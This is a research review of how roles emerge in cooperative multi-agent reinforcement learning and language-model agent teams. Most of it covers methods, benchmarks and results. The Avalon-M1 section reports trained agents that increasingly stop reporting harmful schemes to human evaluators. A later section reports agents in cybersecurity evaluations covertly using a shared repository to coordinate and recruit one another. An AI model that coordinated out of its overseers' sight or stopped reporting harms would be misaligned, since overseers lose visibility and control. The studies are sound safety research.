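*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) represents an agent's role as three numbers. At every step, a network reads the agent's observation and outputs a bell curve for each number, and the agent draws the number from that curve. Another network turns the role into the parameters the agent uses to rate its actions. Different roles can therefore lead agents to behave differently, but agents with similar roles still behave similarly and learn from each other's experience.

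Nothing in this design gives the roles any meaning, so training has to do it. ROMA minimizes a sum of three losses, or measures of error:

L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D.

L_TD, the ordinary loss in value decomposition, measures how badly the system predicts the team's reward. The weights λ_I and λ_D, set to 0.0001 and 0.01, control how much the other two losses count.

L_I makes an agent's role identifiable from its behavior. A separate network guesses the role from the agent's history, and the loss measures how far this guess is from the role that the current observation produces:

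L_I = E[D_KL(p(ρ_i | o_i) ‖ q(ρ_i | τ_i, o_i))].

Here ρ_i is agent i's role, o_i is its current observation, and τ_i is its history. E is an average over past experience, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A role that kept changing from step to step would be hard to guess, so this loss also keeps roles steady.

L_D makes roles differ. For each pair of agents, it adds two quantities that the method scales to lie between 0 and 1. One measures how well agent j's history predicts agent i's role, and the other, d_ij, is a learned score for how dissimilar their histories are. Training pushes the sum up to 1, so two agents must either have similar roles or behave differently. To stop the system from simply scoring every pair as dissimilar, the loss also penalizes high scores:

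L_D = E[‖D‖ − Σ min(q(ρ_i | τ_j, o_j) + d_ij, 1)],

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. In a battle of 10 Marines against 11, roles at first depended on position, as the Marines formed an arc. Later they depended on health, with the healthiest Marines moving forward to draw fire while injured ones fell back. The Marines divided the labor without specializing, because a Marine's role changed as it lost health.

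ROMA won more often than QMIX, the value-decomposition method it builds on, even against an enlarged QMIX with a similar number of parameters. L_D contributed more than L_I. With both losses removed, ROMA never won on a hard map called MMM2, but this version also did worse than plain QMIX on two of the three maps compared. Drawing roles at random may make learning harder, in which case the losses partly make up for that difficulty.

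### Paying agents to be recognizable

Jiang and Lu's method, EOI, changes the reward instead. It trains a classifier, a network that looks at an observation and estimates the probability that it came from each agent. Agent i then receives

r + α p(i | o_i),

where r is the shared reward, p(i | o_i) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct agent, and α sets the size of the bonus. With four agents, one whose observations could be anybody's gets a bonus of about α/4 per step, and one that the classifier always recognizes gets α. Small differences therefore grow. If one agent happens to go left slightly more often, the classifier learns to associate the left side with that agent, which then earns more by going left.

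EOI needs some initial difference between the agents to amplify. Jiang and Lu therefore also train the classifier to make confident predictions, and to make similar predictions for observations that one agent made close together in time. When all the agents started with identical parameters, EOI with these additions did almost as well as when their parameters differed, but without them it did much worse.

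In one test, four agents start at the center of a maze and share a reward at the end for all the dots they have eaten. With QMIX, three of them went to the same room, but with EOI all four went to different rooms. In another test, four firefighters share a tank holding four units of water. Putting out a burning square uses one unit, and pumping at a river adds one. Agents trained with ordinary methods learned to empty the tank and stopped at a score of 4. With EOI, two agents pumped while the other two fought fires in different areas. This division of labor is useful because pumping refills the tank, though it earns nothing directly, like cleaning the river in Cleanup.

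Being recognizable isn't always useful, though. Two cooks standing in opposite corners of a kitchen could earn the full bonus without serving any soup. EOI did well in the maze and the fire game partly because those tasks need agents to be in different places, which the classifier can easily detect. In the maze, too large an α made agents neglect the dots. In two larger games, a battle and ten-a-side football, Jiang and Lu lowered α to zero over training, so by the end the agents learned from the game's reward alone.

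EOI also can't help if all agents see the same thing, because the classifier then has no way to tell them apart. If the observation contains an identity label, the classifier can identify the agent from the label alone, regardless of what the agent is doing.

### Roles that predict what happens next

*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) argues that roles based on past behavior can form too late. If two firefighting drones start with similar observations, they get the same role and fly to the same fire. R3DM therefore rewards roles that change what the agent does next.

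It starts by sorting the agents' histories into a fixed number of clusters and training a network to give similar roles within a cluster and dissimilar roles across clusters. This part comes from an earlier method, ACORM. R3DM then adds a bonus to the team's reward, based on the mutual information between an agent's role and its future, which measures how much knowing the role reduces uncertainty about what follows. For a single step it is

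I = E[log(p(a | τ, z) / p(a | τ)) + log(p(o′ | τ, a, z) / p(o′ | τ, a))],

where z is the role, τ the history, a the action and o′ the next observation. If the role makes no difference, both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Suppose a drone's role makes it fly left with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 on average over all roles. When it flies left, the first term is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. R3DM estimates the second term with two prediction models, only one of which receives the role as input.

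Predicting one step ahead worked as well as predicting two. Predicting five or ten steps ahead made results worse, probably because errors built up.

Goel and colleagues report that R3DM's win rates were up to 20% higher than those of earlier methods on difficult maps in SMAC and SMACv2, a newer version of the benchmark that randomizes unit types and starting positions. On one SMAC map, a single unit lured three enemies away while its teammates split into two groups to attack the rest. But R3DM only matched ACORM's win rate in two of the five-against-five SMACv2 battles. Its advantage was small in the ten-against-eleven battles, where no method learned to win reliably. The comparison left out the simple shared-network method that had become a strong baseline by then.

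### Choosing how different the agents are

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward alone and set the amount of difference directly. In their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), each agent's policy is a shared part plus an individual deviation:

π_i(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_des / SND) π_h,i(o).

System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average distance between two agents' actions when both receive the same observation. The method measures SND on the agents' deviations, then rescales the deviations to reach SND_des, the value the researchers choose. Suppose the shared part gives two agents a pushing force of 0.5, and their deviations are +0.1 and −0.1. Their forces then differ by 0.2. If SND_des is 0.6, the method triples the deviations, so one agent pushes with a force of 0.8 and the other with 0.2.

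Only the average difference between agents has to match the target, so agents can learn where to differ. When two agents had to reach different goals, they differed most in the space between the goals, where they needed to move in opposite directions.

In a game of tag, two chasers shared a point for every step in which they touched an escapee. Chasers with separate, unconstrained networks reached a diversity of about 0.3 and ran after the escapee together. When Bettini and colleagues set the diversity to 0.6, the reward almost doubled. One chaser would follow the escapee around an obstacle while the other cut it off, or one would block its way out while the other tagged it. The unconstrained chasers could have learned these strategies too, but they learned a worse one.

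Forcing agents to differ can also hurt. When two agents had to reach the same goal, reward fell as the required diversity rose, and at a required diversity of 1.0 only one agent reached it. In another task, where four agents inside a large package had to push it to a set location, teams with a diversity of 0 or 0.1 learned fastest, and requiring 1.2 slowed learning. These experiments used only three to five runs per setting, but together they show that the same method can help or harm depending on the task, as the theory of when teams benefit from dividing the work would predict.

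### How far a plain shared network gets

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested a much simpler approach in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. PPO is a general-purpose learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In their SMAC tests, all teammates shared one network, with no role variable and no bonus for being different. In the main version, MAPPO, a second network estimates future reward using extra information about the whole battle, but only during training.

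Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with RODE, a successor to ROMA that gives each role its own subset of actions. With the same amount of training, MAPPO did about as well as RODE or better on 10 of 14 maps. Both methods won over 95% of battles on five of the maps, and the table shows median win rates on the other nine.

| Map | Team's units | RODE | MAPPO, same practice | MAPPO, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
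| 3s_vs_5z | identical | 78.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | identical | 71.1% | 65.6% | 89.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | identical | 78.1% | 78.1% | 88.3% |
| 10m_vs_11m | identical | 95.3% | 81.2% | 96.9% |
| 27m_vs_30m | identical | 96.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| corridor | identical | 65.6% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 3s5z | mixed | 93.8% | 71.9% | 96.9% |
| MMM2 | mixed | 89.8% | 51.6% | 90.6% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | mixed | 96.8% | 75.0% | 84.4% |

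RODE had its clearest advantage on the three maps with mixed units, where it led by more than 20 points after the same amount of training. On maps with identical units, neither method was consistently better. Roles may therefore speed up learning mainly when the game already includes different kinds of unit. Training the other method for longer closed the gap on two of the three mixed maps, but Yu and colleagues took RODE's results from its own paper and did not train RODE for longer. On some maps, results also varied widely between runs.

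They also compared MAPPO on six football drills with CDS, which rewards agents for behaving in ways that reveal their identity. MAPPO scored at least as often as CDS in all six. In the corner-kick drill, MAPPO succeeded 65.5% of the time and CDS 3.8%.

Yu and colleagues measured success rather than how the agents divided the work, so the winning teams may still have had roles. A SMAC agent can observe its own health and unit type, so a shared network can learn to have healers heal and healthy soldiers go first. The results do weaken the claim that teams need special training to develop roles. Wang and colleagues called specialized roles "indispensable" for ROMA's improvement on MMM2, yet Yu and colleagues' tuned version of QMIX, which had no loss terms for roles, won 87.5% of battles there.

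### Newer comparisons

The shared network is still a strong baseline on SMAC. In *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025), MAPPO performed well on every map tested, while EOI and CDS were highly unstable on two of them. A new diversity method in the same paper learned faster than MAPPO, however. The method in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) significantly outperformed MAPPO on SMACv2 by improving credit assignment, so higher win rates on this benchmark don't have to come from roles.

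SMAC may also be a poor test of the benefits of roles. According to *Prism* (2026), the best strategy in SMACv2 is largely the same for every unit, such as firing at the nearest enemy. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, by contrast, each agent controls part of one robot's body, such as its front or hind legs. All the agents in *Prism* received the same observation but had to move different joints, and separate networks did better than a fully shared one. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that sharing parameters was critical on SMAC but did not help in the robot tasks.

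Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report much larger gains from a method that lets agents change behavior at important events, such as a door opening or a teammate disappearing. At each event, a central network takes every agent's observation as input and gives each agent a small adjustment to the shared policy, which the agent keeps until the next event. Like DiCo, the method sets a target for diversity, but it measures diversity across behaviors rather than between particular agents, because an agent may change its behavior several times in one episode.

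In a task where agents start together and must spread out to several targets, this method succeeded almost every time, and DiCo succeeded about 80% of the time. A plain shared network mostly failed, as did *HyperMARL* (2024), which generates each agent's parameters from its identity label and has no bonus for difference. In a simulated football game, this method succeeded nearly 100% of the time and all the alternatives close to 0%.

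Part of this advantage may come from information rather than roles. The central network receives all the agents' observations when it assigns behaviors, which makes it much easier to send two agents to different targets. A fairer test would give a plain shared network the same observations, along with a label or random ranking to tell the agents apart.

### In what sense the roles are emergent

Wang and colleagues describe ROMA's roles as emergent, and Goel and colleagues use the same word for R3DM's. The word is accurate in that nobody told the agents that one should be a decoy or that injured Marines should fall back. The agents discovered which differences helped. But the designers rewarded difference, so some difference after training is expected.

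The designers often decide the number of roles as well. R3DM used three clusters on most maps and four or five on a few. When Goel and colleagues tried between two and eight on one map, final performance was statistically indistinguishable, though learning was fastest with three. The number of clusters is therefore weak evidence of how many jobs the battle contains. EOI in effect pushes every agent towards a different behavior, whatever the task needs. DiCo requires the designer to choose how much the agents' behavior differs, but not in what way, and Büchi and colleagues also have to specify which events matter.

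Roles may come from the game itself. On the StarCraft map MMM2, the team has one Medivac, which heals, along with two Marauders and seven Marines. ROMA's learned dissimilarity score averaged 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. The roles closely matched categories that the game's designers had created, and the agents had to learn how best to use them. The battle of 10 Marines against 11 is better evidence that roles can form during training, because all its units are of the same type.

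Roles can also appear without a bonus for behaving differently, as in many of the Overcooked kitchens. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, seven language-model agents with separate trainable parts played Cleanup without role labels. Three became apple pickers, three became cleaners, and one hardly moved. The split disappeared when the agents had to write map coordinates instead of choosing from a menu.

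### Separating a useful role from mere variety

If a method that encourages teammates to behave differently earns more reward, the roles may not be the reason. Agents that behave differently also try more things during training, which can help a team find a good strategy even if its members end up doing the same job. Goel and colleagues credit much of R3DM's gain to the wider exploration that its bonuses encourage. Wang and colleagues removed the role components from ROMA, but this can't separate the two effects because it also removes the extra exploration.

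Bettini and colleagues' tag experiment comes closer. When they set diversity to 0.3, the level that unconstrained chasers reached on their own, the chasers earned the same reward as the unconstrained ones. The network design therefore doesn't explain the improvement at 0.6, which must come from the higher diversity. But the higher diversity could still have helped mainly by improving exploration.

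A control team could show whether variety alone is enough. It would have the same measured diversity, but its agents' deviations would be random and fixed, so training would change only the shared part of the policy. If this team did worse than one that learned its deviations, the particular differences learned would matter.

Researchers could also test the team without further training by giving every agent the same role partway through an episode. If reward didn't fall, the team wasn't relying on different roles by then, even if they had helped during training. Swapping two agents' roles at the start would be less informative, because identical agents might do just as well with their jobs reversed.

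Büchi and colleagues ran a related test in a task where one agent must stand on a pressure plate to hold a door open. After its teammates go through, one of them can step on a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can leave its plate and follow. When the researchers stopped agents from changing behavior after the start, the last agent stayed stuck behind the door, so this task required agents that could give up a role as well as take one on.

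## Language-model teams that work for a common result

Most of the agents described so far started as random networks with no information about jobs. A language model learns about managers, testers and editors from human text before any team training, and it can act like any of them when prompted. When language models divide the work for a common result, their roles may therefore come from team training or from human text.

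### A chief executive that hires copies of itself

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to run small organizations. One copy of the model plays the CEO. It reads the task, decides which roles it needs, such as "Quantitative Analyst" or "Data Engineer", and hires up to eight specialists. Each specialist is another copy of the model and starts with a title and a job description that the CEO wrote. The CEO also chooses the specialists' tools and can fire them at any time.

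The agents share files and communicate through a message board with channels and direct messages. Any agent can also read a teammate's full record, including its reasoning.

Because all the copies have the same parameters, a specialist's role exists only in its context, the text that the network receives as input. This includes the job description, the task and the agent's own work so far. The job description tells the agent in words what to do, whereas an identity label has no meaning until training gives it one. A teammate writes the description, since the system's designers specified only that there would be a CEO and that it could hire.

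Each specialist exists for only one task. An organization can divide the work among specialists, but none of them can keep the same job across episodes. The network retains only its tendency to hire for certain roles and to play them in certain ways.

### The same credit for every token

Training compares 16 attempts at the same task. If an organization earns a total reward R, and the 16 attempts have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

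A = (R − μ)/σ.

Training applies an attempt's advantage to every token, or piece of text, that any agent in the organization wrote during that attempt. If one of 16 attempts scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26. Training then makes every token in the successful attempt more likely, including those written by a specialist agent that only hindered the others.

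This is a severe form of the credit assignment problem, because a single reward covers up to nine agents and sometimes millions of tokens. Zarov and colleagues did not try to estimate each agent's contribution and instead relied on large amounts of data, using 200 groups of attempts per update at first and up to 900 later. They say it's unclear whether this would work for hundreds of agents.

Two other rules affected how the organizations divided the work. The first was a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the task's budget allowed, so large teams are not evidence that the model found them useful. But the penalty did not depend on which roles the CEO chose. The second was that only reward earned before a deadline counted. The deadline was extended from two hours to just over five during training. Without a deadline, a lone agent that took eight times as long could have earned as much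 as a team.

### More leads and more reviewers

The model trained on 147 kinds of task for 200 updates. The table shows how its organizations changed, both in training and on tasks held out from training.

| Measure | Early in training | End of training | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, as a share of hires in software building | about 1% | 11% | from about 2% to 8.2% |
| Runs with at least one review of a teammate's work | 40% | 67% | 64–87% at the end |
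| Opening plans that split a program by component | 71% | 36% | from 62% to 17% |
| Opening plans with one main builder, plus testing and review | 22% | 49% | up 21 points |
| Runs in which a specialist plans or offers to help a teammate | 10% | towards 60% | – |

Early on, a CEO typically gave each specialist one component of a program, and they all reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO more often hired a Lead Engineer to write the core of the program while others extended, tested and reviewed it.

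The leads acted only partly as their titles suggested. Other specialists read a lead's record 15 times as often as they read another teammate's, and the CEO relied on that record to follow the team's progress. But the leads mainly built things rather than managed. They used work-producing tools twice as often as other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their tool calls went to coordination, compared with 31% for the others.

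The changes depended on the kind of work. In business simulations, the share of hires in risk-related roles rose by 5.8 percentage points. In research tasks, the share of researchers fell by 10.9 points and the share of verifiers rose by 6.4.

Some reviews were clearly useful. In one mathematics task, the CEO suspected a gap in a proof, and a specialist hired as a critic confirmed it with a counterexample. The team submitted another member's proof instead and received full marks. Others were wrong, including one in which a chemist rejected a teammate's correct reading of a molecule's structure.

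Much of the rise in reviews may be due to longer runs, since the average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. If reviews had continued at the same rate per hour, the share of runs with at least one would have risen from 40% to about 63%, close to the 67% that Zarov and colleagues found. Better evidence of a change is that agents used three times as many tokens per hour on reviews by the end, and that the share of hires with reviewing titles doubled from 13% to 26%. Longer runs explain much less of the rise in offers of help. By the same calculation, they would have raised the share of runs with an offer from 10% to only about 18%. However, the researchers did not measure whether these offers led to useful help.

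### What the extra agents were worth

The average score across 16 held-out benchmarks and four team sizes, including a single agent, rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training. At the end of training, organizations with up to eight hires scored higher than a single copy of the model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and their average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

An organization also writes far more text than a single agent, so Zarov and colleagues added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organization. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and another copy of the model picked one of their answers. The table gives some of the results.

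| Benchmark | One agent | Organization of up to eight hires | One agent, same number of tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
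| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the organization beat the single agent, giving that agent the same number of tokens recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The eight separate agents scored within a point of the organization on average. Dividing the work helped most on JobBench, where different agents can do different parts of the task. The separate agents did better in web search, where one lucky attempt is often enough.

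Large organizations did worse than a single agent on two of the three coding benchmarks. On the software repairs, allowing up to two hires raised the score to 35.3%, but allowing up to eight lowered it to 23.5%. In a season of simulated betting, the eight-hire organization lost 23% of its money and the single agent lost about 4%.

The clearest advantage was speed. An organization took a third of the time to reach about the same average score as the single agent that used the same number of tokens. An Olympiad proof, for example, took 48 minutes instead of 132. These times are estimates that assume each copy of the model runs at a fixed speed.

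None of these comparisons shows how much the roles contributed. The organization may have done well because its members worked in parallel, regardless of their titles. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much any single change, such as adding leads or reviews, improved the results.

### Cooperation and reporting outside training

Zarov and colleagues also tested copies of the model, saved at different points in training, in situations it had not trained on. One was a three-round stag hunt with eight agents. In each round, an agent could choose the hare for a guaranteed payoff of 4, or the stag for a higher payoff that required at least six of the eight to choose it. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of rounds in which the group coordinated fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

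The agents increasingly justified the hare as the safe choice because others might not hunt the stag, but they did not talk more about self-interest. This caution is partly self-fulfilling. If each of the other seven agents independently chooses the stag with probability 0.56, at least five of them will do so only about a third of the time, so an agent who expects this has good reason to choose the hare.

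Some kinds of cooperation did not decline. In a game with a common fund, agents that could punish each other contributed 94–97% of their money at every stage of training. Without punishment, contributions rose from 49% to 81%, fell to 31% and ended at about 51%. Zarov and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the agents' cooperation depends more on enforcement or on a payoff within the same episode, and less on trust. Unlike in training, each agent in these games kept its own payoff instead of sharing a reward.

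Three further tests measured whether agents would refuse to do harm and report it to humans. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee, and none of the 2,400 agents did. In the earliest copy tested, from update 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector. In copies from update 100 onwards, this happened in at most 7% of runs.

In the second test, other agents pressed the group to join a cyberattack. No agent joined at any stage, but the share of runs in which an agent reported this to the human evaluators fell from 77% to zero.

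The third test involved a falsified safety report. At every stage, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign it. The share who also told a regulator fell from 68% to 36%, rose back to 68% and ended at 53%, so there was no clear overall decline.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the organization, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not train a model alone on the same tasks for comparison, so the decline may not be due to the shared reward. Long training on tasks with no reward for reporting might have had the same effect on a single agent.

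### Small models without job titles

The agents in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* had no CEO or job titles. They used models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, which stayed frozen during training. Each agent had its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable parameters. At each decision, the agent chose from a menu of feasible actions such as "eat apple" or "clean dirt", and an ordinary program worked out the individual movements.

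All agents in a team received the same advantage, calculated much as in Avalon-M1, but each adapter learned only from its own agent's decisions. In Cleanup, where someone has to clean the river for apples to grow, this training led the agents to divide into pickers and cleaners, as described earlier, and the team collected an average of 93 apples per game. When all seven agents shared one adapter, the average was 0.1.

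The printed prompts include the agent's number and position, so one shared adapter could in principle have learned a different role for each agent. It did not learn these roles in training, though it sometimes produced a good round before losing the behavior again. Avalon-M1's single network may have avoided this problem because its agents received job descriptions rather than just numbers. In a third game, Commons Harvest, agents don't need different roles, and a shared adapter collected nearly as many apples as separate ones (90 compared with 96).

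The researchers compared the adapters using one training run of each kind, and they checked the roles in only one run. The three pickers in that run ate 57 to 60 apples each, or about 175 in total, almost twice the team's reported average. The run may have been unusually successful, or the researchers may have measured it over a longer game.

### Running each cook alone

The same training method produced a less useful difference between agents in the Overcooked kitchen where each cook could reach everything. The team delivered 6.8 soups per game, although most of one cook's decisions were to wait and neither cook passed anything to the other.

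The researchers then ran each cook alone in the same kitchen. One delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so both had learned the whole job, and the team's reward was not evidence that they depended on each other. If the solo games were as long as the team games, the pair delivered more than either cook did alone, so the less active cook may still have contributed something.

For comparison, the researchers used a kitchen in which neither cook could make a soup without the other, so each cook alone inevitably delivered none. The team delivered 7.57 soups. This score is the evidence that the cooks had learned to coordinate, because every soup required them to pass items across the counter.

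Agents can also help their team by waiting. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only on patches where at least one remains. After training, about two agents picked apples while the other five mostly waited. Two or three of the six patches survived to the end, whereas the untrained team had destroyed all six about halfway through. The number of apples rose only from 77 to 98 in this test, so the reward alone showed little of how much the agents' behavior had changed.

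### Learning roles as written instructions

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, improved a team's written instructions without changing the models' parameters. Their mathematics team combined o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. One member read transcripts of the team's earlier attempts at a problem and proposed changes to the roles, the order of discussion and who saw which messages. The team tried each proposal on the same problem. If the team solved it, they also tested the proposal on five other problems, and the results guided later changes.

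After practicing on 15 competition problems, the team kept ten sets of instructions and used them unchanged on new problems. For each problem, the team followed all ten in turn, and one member chose the final answer from the results.

Some roles depended on what a particular model was good at. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes caught cases that the others had missed, but it also made reasoning errors. Under one set of instructions, it therefore suggested alternatives, and the other two models checked them without it. In a second team, which practiced on science questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash became a final auditor that looked for well-supported claims the group had dropped. Because these instructions assign a job to the same model on every problem, they produce specialization in the strict sense, unlike the temporary jobs in Avalon-M1.

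On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the first team answered 66.7% of questions correctly on average, while its best member alone answered 48.8%. The strongest model reached 58.7% when it played every role itself with about the same total computation, and three copies of o3-mini following the same instructions reached 56.0%. The instructions therefore worked best when the team members had different abilities. Methods that learn roles had a similar advantage in StarCraft battles with mixed units.

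Pappu and colleagues argue that the team also created solutions that no member had found. A perfect judge choosing among the members' individual answers would have been right on only 59.0% of questions. But this comparison favors the team, which had ten attempts at each problem. A larger collection of individual answers would also have contained more correct ones. A stricter test would let the judge choose from as many individual answers as could be produced with the team's total computation.

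The gain almost disappeared on knowledge and logic questions, where the second team scored 72.8%, compared with 72.1% for one model playing all the roles. The team produced at least one correct answer to 87.9% of these questions but often failed to select it. Across the two teams' eight benchmarks, gains over the best member tended to be larger where outside judges could more easily tell correct reasoning from incorrect.

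### Matching the team to the task

In *Language model teams as distributed systems* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues apply ideas from distributed computing, the study of many computers working together, to teams of language models, much as the Overcooked research used Amdahl's law. They find that the benefit of adding models follows the field's classical laws and depends on the structure of the task. They also confirm the prediction that centralized and decentralized teams have different weaknesses.

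A formula in *Avalon-M1* shows why a larger team may not be faster. For a team of n agents, it gives the time needed relative to one agent as

T = (1 − p) + p/(nφρ) + d,

where p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, φ is the share of their time they spend on the task itself, and ρ is the share of their parallel work that is useful rather than duplicated. The last term, d, is any delay caused by coordination while nobody can work.

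Suppose nine agents can do 80% of a task in parallel. With no coordination costs, they need 29% of the time that one agent would. If they spend 30% of their time coordinating, waste a fifth of their parallel work and add a delay equal to 5% of the single agent's time, they need 41%. If only 20% of the task can run in parallel, the same team needs 89%. If the delay is as large a fraction of the single agent's time as the part of the task that can run in parallel, a team of any size will be no faster than one agent.

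In Zarov and colleagues' organizations, the share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% with a budget of one specialist to 30% with eight. The fitted trend implies that eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as many lines of code as one. Output grew faster on open-ended tasks than on tasks with a fixed specification, such as rewriting an existing program. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, though, since a good division of labor might produce a shorter program.

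How agents are grouped can affect their results even when their number and abilities stay the same. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten working as separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task, and choosing it improved results by up to 13 points.

In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 difficult research-level mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 8 (35%), and a team of four solved 13 (57%). An organization that explored different approaches in phases, then had a team check promising answers, solved 18 (78%). The results support organizing the search carefully, but there were few problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of different roles from that of exploring more approaches.

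A team may also be an expensive way to improve a model's work. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, with a lead agent that could delegate parts of the task. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four comparisons, GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, showed a statistically significant difference in score.

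### Trained roles and remembered ones

The idea of a Lead Engineer did not originate with Avalon-M1. Its network was trained on human text, and then on 38,374 examples produced by another language model, before training on the shared reward began. The system also started with a CEO at the top. Zarov and colleagues accept that both this structure and the earlier training text may have influenced the roles.

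Training increased lead roles from 1% to 11% of hires. The model had already learned the title from human text, so that text alone doesn't explain the increase. Hiring leads may have improved the result, or training may have reinforced a habit that happened to occur in successful runs, since every token in those runs received the same credit.

Familiarity with human organizations also wasn't enough to make a team effective. When Zarov and colleagues put two other language models into the same system without this training, the eight-hire organizations did worse than single agents on 12 of 16 benchmarks for each model. But this may be because the models were unfamiliar with the system's tools.

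Researchers could separate remembered titles from learned ways of working by replacing "Lead Engineer" and "Verifier" with meaningless names while leaving the job descriptions and tools unchanged. If the agents worked just as well, the titles themselves would not matter. Giving the fully trained model plans and job descriptions from early in training would test how much of the improvement came from better assignments rather than better work by each specialist.

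Hierarchies can also form even when the models aren't trained on the team's result during the task. Zarov and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5, with only messaging tools, formed a two-level hierarchy while translating mathematics into a proof-checking language, with about a dozen copies leading smaller groups. The same model did not form this hierarchy on a different task, so it wasn't just copying one standard organization chart.

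Pappu and colleagues describe a less welcome example from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared software repository as a message board. One agent issued hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters to find others willing to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Nobody had designed these roles for the evaluation, and the agents had no common task.

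The small models in Cleanup are the best evidence here that roles can come from training on a shared reward. Without training, they collected no apples, even with the menu of actions. Human text could help them understand what "clean dirt" meant, but they could not have learned from it which three of the seven agents should clean.

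## What teammates know about one another

When two teammates do different jobs and keep out of each other's way, each may be predicting what the other will do, or only reacting to the state of the task. In the second case, teammates with settled roles don't need to predict each other, because an agent that always does the same job only has to notice when that job needs doing. Prediction could still matter earlier, while they are working out who does what.

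A teammate model is information inside an agent that predicts what a particular teammate will do, know or want. It doesn't have to be detailed or occupy a separate part of the network.

### One onion short

Suppose a pot contains two of the three onions it needs. One cook usually brings the onions, and the other, the server, is empty-handed and goes to get a dish. The server may have predicted that its partner will bring the third onion. Or it may be following the rule "when the pot has two onions, get a dish", which earned reward in training because this partner always brought the third. The rule contains nothing about the partner, but it works as well as a prediction would, as long as the partner keeps its habits.

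One test is to hide the partner from the server. A server that follows a simple rule should carry on as before, while one that predicts from its partner's movements should do worse. Neither result would be conclusive. Some simple rules use the partner's position, such as "whoever is nearer the onions fetches them", and a server following one of these would also do worse. A predicting server might still do well by remembering its partner's habits or noticing how fast the pots fill.

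Researchers can also change the partner's habits partway through a game. Suppose the server starts out 95% sure that its partner is reliable rather than idle. A reliable partner brings a needed onion within ten steps 90% of the time, while an idle one does so only 10% of the time. After ten steps without an onion, the odds that the partner is reliable fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1. After twenty steps they are about 1 to 4, and the server fetches the onion itself. But a server with the rule "if the pot has been one onion short for twenty steps, fetch one" would do the same.

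The next time a pot is one onion short, the predicting server now expects its partner to be idle and fetches the onion at once, while the other server waits another twenty steps. A more informative test is therefore to put an agent in the same situation after different experiences with its partner. If it acts differently, it has kept some information about the partner, even if only a record of how slowly the pots fill.

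A third test is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts something, such as the partner's next move, from the agent's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the agent uses it. The probe may also have worked out the answer itself from data that the agent merely passed along. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a single agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, checks for this by training similar probes on the raw observation. If a probe predicts better from the internal activity than from the observation, the agent has probably done some of the computation.

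### Who would join the attack

Berner and colleagues read plans from OpenAI Five's memory. For each enemy building, a small network took one hero's memory as input and predicted whether that hero would soon help destroy the building. Events further in the future counted for less, so the outputs are not probabilities.

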